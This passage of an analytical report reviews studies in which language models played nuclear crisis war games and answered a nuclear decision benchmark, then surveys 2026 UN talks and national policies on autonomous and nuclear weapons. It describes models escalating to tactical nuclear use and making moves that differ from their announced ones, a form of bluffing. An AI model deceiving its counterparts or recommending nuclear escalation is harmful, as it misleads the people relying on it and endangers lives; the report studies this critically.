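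The models also differed in how well their announcements matched their moves. At low levels of escalation, Claude's moves matched its announcements 84% of the time, but in the middle range it escalated further than announced 70% of the time. Gemini's moves matched its announcements only half the time overall. The models had to make an announcement and a separate real move, and they were told to assess each other's credibility, so the rules invited bluffing. Payne's description of the mismatches as "spontaneous" deception is therefore too strong.

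### The 95% figure

Some press reports said that the models launched nuclear strikes in 95% of the games. In his main results, Payne gives 95% as the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which could mean only announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Later in the paper, he also gives 95% as the share of games with tactical nuclear use, so the press reports had some basis.

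The second figure may be too high. It appears to count every move from a limited nuclear strike upwards, and two of those moves are only threats. A model that threatened to destroy cities without firing anything would count as having used a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions only three threats of this kind, so most of the 20 games probably included a strike. The safest summary is that nuclear signalling by both sides was nearly universal, tactical use was common, and only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war, once.

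### What a deadline changed

GPT-5.2 changed the most when a game had a deadline. It reached the level of tactical use in 17% of cases without a deadline and in every case with one, and it went from losing all four games against other models to winning six of eight. Its average move rose from 78 to 200 on the hidden scale. The other two models hardly changed, with Claude going from 187 to 198 and Gemini from 183 to 180. Deadlines may therefore have had a large effect on one model that otherwise looked cautious, but they did not make language models in general more aggressive.

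The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If GPT-5.2's six wins had been spread at random across its 12 games, all six would have been in games with deadlines only about 3% of the time. But the deadline may not have been the cause, because the games with deadlines also had different stories from the games without them. In one, the instructions said that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, the player's government faced destruction, and the instructions said that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

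The best evidence that the deadline mattered comes from a lower-stakes game about mining rights, in which whoever held more territory after 15 turns would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and chose a limited nuclear strike, writing that there was "no future turn to recover", and it won the game. Payne also reports that in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained even when the instructions said that it had to strike first to survive. A cleaner test would run the same scenario many times with and without a deadline.

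The scoring also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more severe move usually gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. Civilian deaths did not count against the winner, and the players could not negotiate a settlement. If both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, the game ended in mutual destruction, but a side that chose it alone could win. These rules make it less surprising that no model picked any of the eight concessions in about 650 moves, since a person who wanted to win might have avoided them too.

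But the rules can't explain why the models behaved differently, because all three played under the same ones. When GPT-5.2 played itself without a deadline, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and their game was over by the seventh. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training that rewards answers people approve of, but he can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training data.

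### The same questions, asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested language models without an opponent or a score. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and the team varied which country faced each decision to produce 9,514 questions. Eight models answered each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. About half the scenarios were crises, in which the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

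Depending on the model, between 8% and 23% of recommendations in a crisis involved nuclear weapons, and almost all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

GPT-5.2, which was in both studies, reached the level of tactical nuclear use in every one of Payne's deadline games but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers here. Some of this gap comes from counting games in one study and single answers in the other. A 2% chance on each turn would lead to nuclear use in about 20% of 11-turn games, the average length of games with a deadline. That is far below 100%, so the opponent, the score and the story must have mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 may have no fixed willingness to use nuclear weapons, so neither figure can be taken as a measure of it.

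Jensen and colleagues found that changing the country's name affected models' recommendations more than adding pressure did. In otherwise identical scenarios, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use an average of 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised a nuclear strike as a possible response increased the rate by at most 8 percentage points, and the increase was significant for only three of the eight models. The differences between countries are not necessarily bias, since some countries, such as Pakistan, threaten to use nuclear weapons early in a war, and a good adviser would know that. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

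The answers were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. The researchers had set the models to give varied answers and shuffled the order of the options each time, so some disagreement was to be expected. Different settings might make the answers more consistent, but that would not make the advice better. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in crises and also recommended nuclear use most often.

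Caution in a crisis did not carry over to other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in crises but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. Testing only crisis decisions could therefore mislead a buyer about how a model would handle a treaty negotiation. Nearly every model advised countries against acquiring nuclear weapons at least 99% of the time.

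The fixed options may explain some of the refusals to cooperate. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of arms-control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. In crises, they chose it in 12 of 64 answers. A real adviser could also ask for more information or suggest a private message to the other side, but a model choosing among five options cannot.

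### Comparing people with models

In the most direct comparison, Lamparth and colleagues in 2024 gave national-security experts and language models the same US-China war game, which had no nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, the result shows that models can be more aggressive than the experts and that the models' choices shift when the scenario changes. This comparison is better evidence of a difference between people and models than comparing Payne's games with a human war game that had different rules.

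People and models seem to respond differently to nuclear threats, but the results are hard to compare. In the British surveys, people were less willing to cross Putin's line after an explicit threat than after a vague one. In Payne's games, opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level moves, and he concludes that threats usually provoked escalation. But he gives no figure for how often opponents would have de-escalated anyway. A rate of 10% after other moves would mean that nuclear moves worked fairly well, while a rate of 40% would mean that they backfired. Most of the people surveyed did not change sides after an explicit threat either, since support for crossing the line fell by only 9 points.

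The studies agree more clearly that the details of a question matter a great deal. One sentence about a computer making the final decision may have changed the result of a British survey. Shrivastava and colleagues found in 2024 that rewording the description of a military crisis, or asking the same question again, changed what models decided. In 2026 Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

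Models also may not share the fear that has restrained people in real nuclear crises. Payne raises this as one reason why the models in his games used tactical nuclear weapons so readily. This is plausible, but his games can't test it, because people playing them would not be afraid either. A useful next step would be to have people with experience of nuclear planning play the same games, with the same rules and scoring. If they also used tactical weapons in most games, the rules would be the more likely explanation.

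### Advice to a commander

Language models are more likely to influence a decision to launch nuclear weapons through staff work, much as Maven already influences conventional attacks. Nobody in these studies proposed letting a model launch the weapons itself.

Suppose a staff officer asks a model how to respond to the destruction of a radar, and the model has a 20% chance of recommending a nuclear threat each time. He will probably get a conventional answer if he asks once, and may conclude that the model is cautious. But if he asks five times, the chance that at least one answer recommends a nuclear threat is about 67%. The commander who reads his report will normally see one answer with a confident explanation, and won't know that asking again might have produced a different one.

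The officer might also write that the government must act by midnight, because his superiors told him so. Payne's results suggest that this wording could turn a restrained model into an aggressive one, though the evidence is for one model in a few games. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that an officer who knows a little about AI might be especially likely to accept the answer. None of these experiments combined these steps, so nobody knows whether the commander would notice the problem or how often the advice would change his decision.

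Asking a model the same question several times, shuffling the options and removing the deadline would reveal some unstable advice with little effort, but not advice that is consistently wrong. Armed forces could study the effect of wrong advice by giving officers the same crisis scenario with good advice, bad advice or none, and recording how often they changed their plans.

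## What states have agreed about autonomous and nuclear weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and none limits the use of AI in nuclear forces. States have produced a non-binding expert text on autonomous conventional weapons and several political statements that people should control the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

### The expert text of September 2026

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 128 countries have ratified it and decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

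In 2023 the members asked a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) to draft elements of an instrument, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) on 4 September 2026. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the report in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. He said the report describes what counts as such a weapon, confirms that the law of war applies, and requires human judgement and control. He said it also covers risk reduction over a weapon's lifetime and responsibility for its use.

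The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, a working draft from December 2025, describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can still meet this description if a person sets the target's parameters in advance. According to another automatic transcript from the United Nations, in den Bosch explained on the last day of the talks that the newer wording classifies a system by what it can do, whatever its designers meant it for. On that reading, personnel who pick out a particular enemy formation have chosen a specific group of targets, but if they name only a class of targets and the system decides which members to attack, the system is autonomous.

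This means the drone in the earlier example, which a commander sends to attack any armoured vehicle on a stretch of road, is an autonomous weapon. The drone in the Zaporizhzhia strike would also be one if its software did choose among the propane tanks. But in den Bosch recorded this understanding before the group adopted the paragraph, and states could still dispute it.

A test based on capability also seems to cover some old weapons. *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) points out that Phalanx, a US Navy defensive gun in service since 1980, searches for, evaluates, tracks and engages threats without operator input. Phalanx would not be banned just for fitting the description, because the text describes a category and does not ban everything in it. The December draft prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its users can't anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. It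 also recommends limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.

### What the group cut

The December draft also had a paragraph telling states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that can't comply with the law of war. On 3 September, in den Bosch removed it. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some delegations objected that "shall" implied a treaty, while he feared that "should" would weaken duties states already have.

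Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that further cuts removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability from the final version. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, says that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Austria complained that a few delegations, which it didn't name, had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

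The loss of predictability matters for weapons that use machine learning because the same detector can be reliable against a military column and mostly wrong in a district with few targets. The ban on effects that users can't anticipate might still rule out the second use, but a commander can apply it only if he knows about the difference.

Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that words such as "must" only restate duties a country already has. Turkey, the United States and Israel are not parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that requires legal reviews of new weapons. The same sentence in the report can therefore describe a treaty obligation for one country and a national policy for another.

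### The November review conference

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a rulebook. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted binding rules drafted within a year. According to Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026), Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States then proposed five years of discussions on optional guidelines. Israel was also reluctant to accept binding rules.

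On 21 November, delegates reached a compromise that gives a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed on "develop". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a negotiating mandate.

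Reports give very different figures for how many states want a treaty. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules in September, including 70 CCW members, about 55% of the membership. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) puts the number pushing for quick adoption of such rules in November at nearly 100. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, according to an ICRC statement quoted by Anews. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate "an instrument", which could be non-binding, so the figure of 163 is poor evidence of support for a binding treaty.

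The majority could negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. That would avoid the veto, but a treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would leave out several countries that make and use autonomous weapons. The treaty might still influence those countries by making the weapons less acceptable to allies and buyers.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It said the law of war already applied in full, human control ensured compliance, and each state should decide how to exercise that control. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Russia is right that the law of war already applies in full. An army may not attack civilians with any weapon, and a commander can't escape responsibility by blaming software. A more accurate weapon might also kill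 fewer bystanders than artillery would.

Existing law also has an advantage over a technical treaty, because it doesn't become obsolete when designers change the technology. A ban on indiscriminate attack would still apply in a few years, when a ban on a certain kind of neural network might be useless.

The ICRC accepts that existing law applies but thinks it leaves too much unsettled. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The law protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which software would reliably respect this protection. It would also limit other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. A tank normally remains a military object,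 while a bus that carried troops in the morning may be full of civilians when the weapon finds it in the afternoon.

The ICRC has the better argument on weapons that target people. A general duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians doesn't specify an acceptable error rate, and states could interpret it very differently. A clear ban would be easier to teach and apply. Its main drawback is that it would also prohibit some attacks that are lawful today, such as an attack on soldiers in a trench with no civilians or wounded nearby.

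Some of the evidence that campaigners cite for a treaty is weaker. According to Mother Jones, drones caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026, but that figure includes drones that people steer throughout the attack, which a treaty on autonomy would not restrict.

### American and British policy

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which requires weapon designs to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some human-supervised defensive weapons are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for an urgent military need. The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons.

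A directive binds only the department that issued it, which can change it without asking Congress. Sari still used the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon in 2026, but the policy around it has become more favourable to AI. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes a promise in President Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy to dominate autonomous weapons and a January 2026 Pentagon memo on adopting AI faster.

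American delegations to the CCW talks have consistently opposed fixed wording such as "meaningful human control", according to *Human Responsibility Retained*, an article from the Lieber Institute, the US military academy's centre on the law of war. The preference for "judgment" over "control" matters because a commander who studies a weapon's test results and then sends it into an empty stretch of desert has exercised judgment, even if he cannot stop it afterwards.

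Britain opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", but under its 2022 policy people can provide this by setting a system's limits in advance. The dispute is over whether that is enough or a person must choose each target. In 2023 the government declined a House of Lords committee's request to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. This leaves the government flexibility but makes its promise hard to test, because a minister and a critic could agree on every fact about a weapon and still disagree about whether the policy allows it.

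### Limits set by AI companies

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon, which required its models to run only in the cloud.

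A supplier's limit can take effect much sooner than a treaty, but it applies only to that supplier's products. The Pentagon can buy from someone else, and an army can build a target detector from public models without help from a leading AI company. Such a limit also still allows many military uses. Mother Jones reports that the Pentagon was using Claude in the war with Iran. That use would be compatible with a ban on fully autonomous weapons if a person approved every attack.

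A company that knows its model is unreliable is right to refuse to sell it for a job in which mistakes kill people. Anthropic's case was strongest on this technical point, because it knows more about its models' failures than its customers do. It is still reasonable to object to letting companies decide, because voters can remove a government but not a chief executive.

### Promises about nuclear launch

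President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political statement, and neither country accepted inspections or a legal obligation. They also didn't define human control, so giving a president two minutes to approve a plan written by software would be consistent with the statement.

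The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in a 2022 paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They said they would keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" could extend the promise beyond the final order to early warning and advice. But an analyst who glances at a machine's warning before passing it on is involved, so the promise doesn't rule out automation bias.

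In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution, which is not legally binding, urges states with nuclear weapons to keep these systems under human control and oversight. The nuclear-armed states withheld their support. One likely reason is that the resolution covers the whole command system, and some of them want to use AI in it for warning and cyber defence. They may also have feared that endorsing it would lead to demands for details about their most secret networks. A state could have either concern and still want humans to make any decision to launch.

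In September 2025, an international commission of experts went further and, according to CIGI, recommended that AI programs never be able to authorise nuclear strikes. The recommendation is clearer than "human control" because it specifies something the software must not be able to do, but it doesn't bind any government.

### A weapon that falls between the two sets of talks

The table shows how each text would apply if a country sent autonomous drones with ordinary explosives to hunt for an opponent's mobile nuclear launchers.

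| Text | Subject | Legal force | Application to the drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW expert report, 2026 | Autonomous conventional weapons | None of its own; restates existing duties | Covers them, mainly to protect civilians and soldiers |
| Directive 3000.09 | US autonomous weapons | Binds the Pentagon | Requires a review, if the drones are American |
| US–China statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise | None, since the drones are not nuclear weapons |
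| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | AI in nuclear command systems | Recommendation | None, unless those systems direct the drones |

The December draft of the CCW text doesn't mention nuclear weapons. A drone strike on a nuclear launcher in an empty forest could comply with every rule in the draft, because the launcher is a military target, no civilians are nearby, and the drone did what its user expected. The state that owned the launcher might still conclude that someone was trying to disarm it.

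The ICRC's proposed limit would not help here, since its examples of acceptable targets include missiles and military radars. Its reasoning is sound for protecting civilians, but a missile may be nuclear and a radar may be used to detect nuclear attack. An autonomous weapon that follows the ICRC's rule could therefore still cause the inadvertent escalation that theorists of entanglement worry about.

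A commander who followed the draft's advice to limit where his drones operate and what types of target they attack could keep them away from known nuclear sites. But the draft gives him no reason to do so unless civilians are at risk, and he may not know which radars serve nuclear forces.

The law of war has never generally forbidden conventional attacks on nuclear forces, and a crewed bomber could destroy the same nuclear launcher as an autonomous weapon. But with an autonomous weapon, it is possible that nobody on the attacking side chose that particular launcher. The attacking government might then have to explain an attack it hadn't known about.

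There is a similar gap for nuclear weapons that choose their own targets. If a person orders the launch of a torpedo like Poseidon and its software then picks the ship or port to destroy, a human has still made "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Russia was not part of the Lima statement in any case, and the CCW is a treaty about conventional weapons.

States could close part of the gap by agreeing on places that autonomous weapons must avoid. One precedent is the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear installations, under which they exchange lists of sites every January. Such a list would work for large early-warning radars, whose locations are well known, but not for mobile launchers, which survive by hiding. An attacker would also need some assurance that the defender wasn't abusing the list, for example by putting ordinary air defences next to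 a protected radar.

### Why software is hard to verify

Under New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors could visit a missile base and count the warheads on a chosen missile. But a technician can change a drone's software in minutes, faster than anyone could change the number of warheads on a missile, and the drone may look the same from the outside.

If 5% of a country's 1,000 drones carry banned software, inspectors who examine 20 at random have about a 64% chance of finding at least one violation. If they find none, the country could still install it on all 1,000 the next day. Inspectors could compare a digital fingerprint of the software with one the country had declared, but this would only prove what was on those 20 drones at that moment. Most armies would also refuse to reveal the code, since an opponent could search it for weaknesses.

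Records of each attack may be easier to check than the weapons themselves. A weapon could store its sensor images, the target it selected and any human approval, and an investigator could examine these records after a disputed strike. The references to traceability that states cut from the September text could have supported such checks. But the owner controls the records, and a loitering munition usually destroys its copy on impact.

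Human control over nuclear launch is even harder to verify. A government could let inspectors watch an exercise in which officers approve every step, but the inspectors couldn't rule out a second mode that skips those approvals. The Soviet Union kept its Perimeter launch system secret for years, and former officials still disagree about what its duty officers had to do.

Agreements can still work without inspections. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers has none, and armies have generally not used lasers designed to blind people. But such lasers were never very important to winning a war. States would be much more tempted to cheat on an agreement restricting drones that can hit their targets despite jamming, because those drones are important to winning.

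### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. That agreement set rules for how crews should behave near each other, such as not aiming guns at the other side's ships, without limiting how many ships either navy had. The two navies met regularly to discuss violations.

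A modern version could require countries to tell each other quickly when an autonomous weapon malfunctions, and could set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near other forces. It wouldn't require anyone to reveal code or give up a weapon, so it should be easier to agree on than a ban. In 2022 India took two days to acknowledge publicly that it had fired a missile into Pakistan by mistake, and in a crisis even two hours might have been too long.

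A government could also misuse the agreement by ordering an attack and then blaming the software. Its opponent would want to see the weapon's records before believing the excuse, but even an innocent government might refuse to show them because they would reveal how the weapon finds its targets. Drones with no radio would also be a problem. They are the hardest to jam, but they can't identify themselves to a nearby ship or receive an order to turn back.
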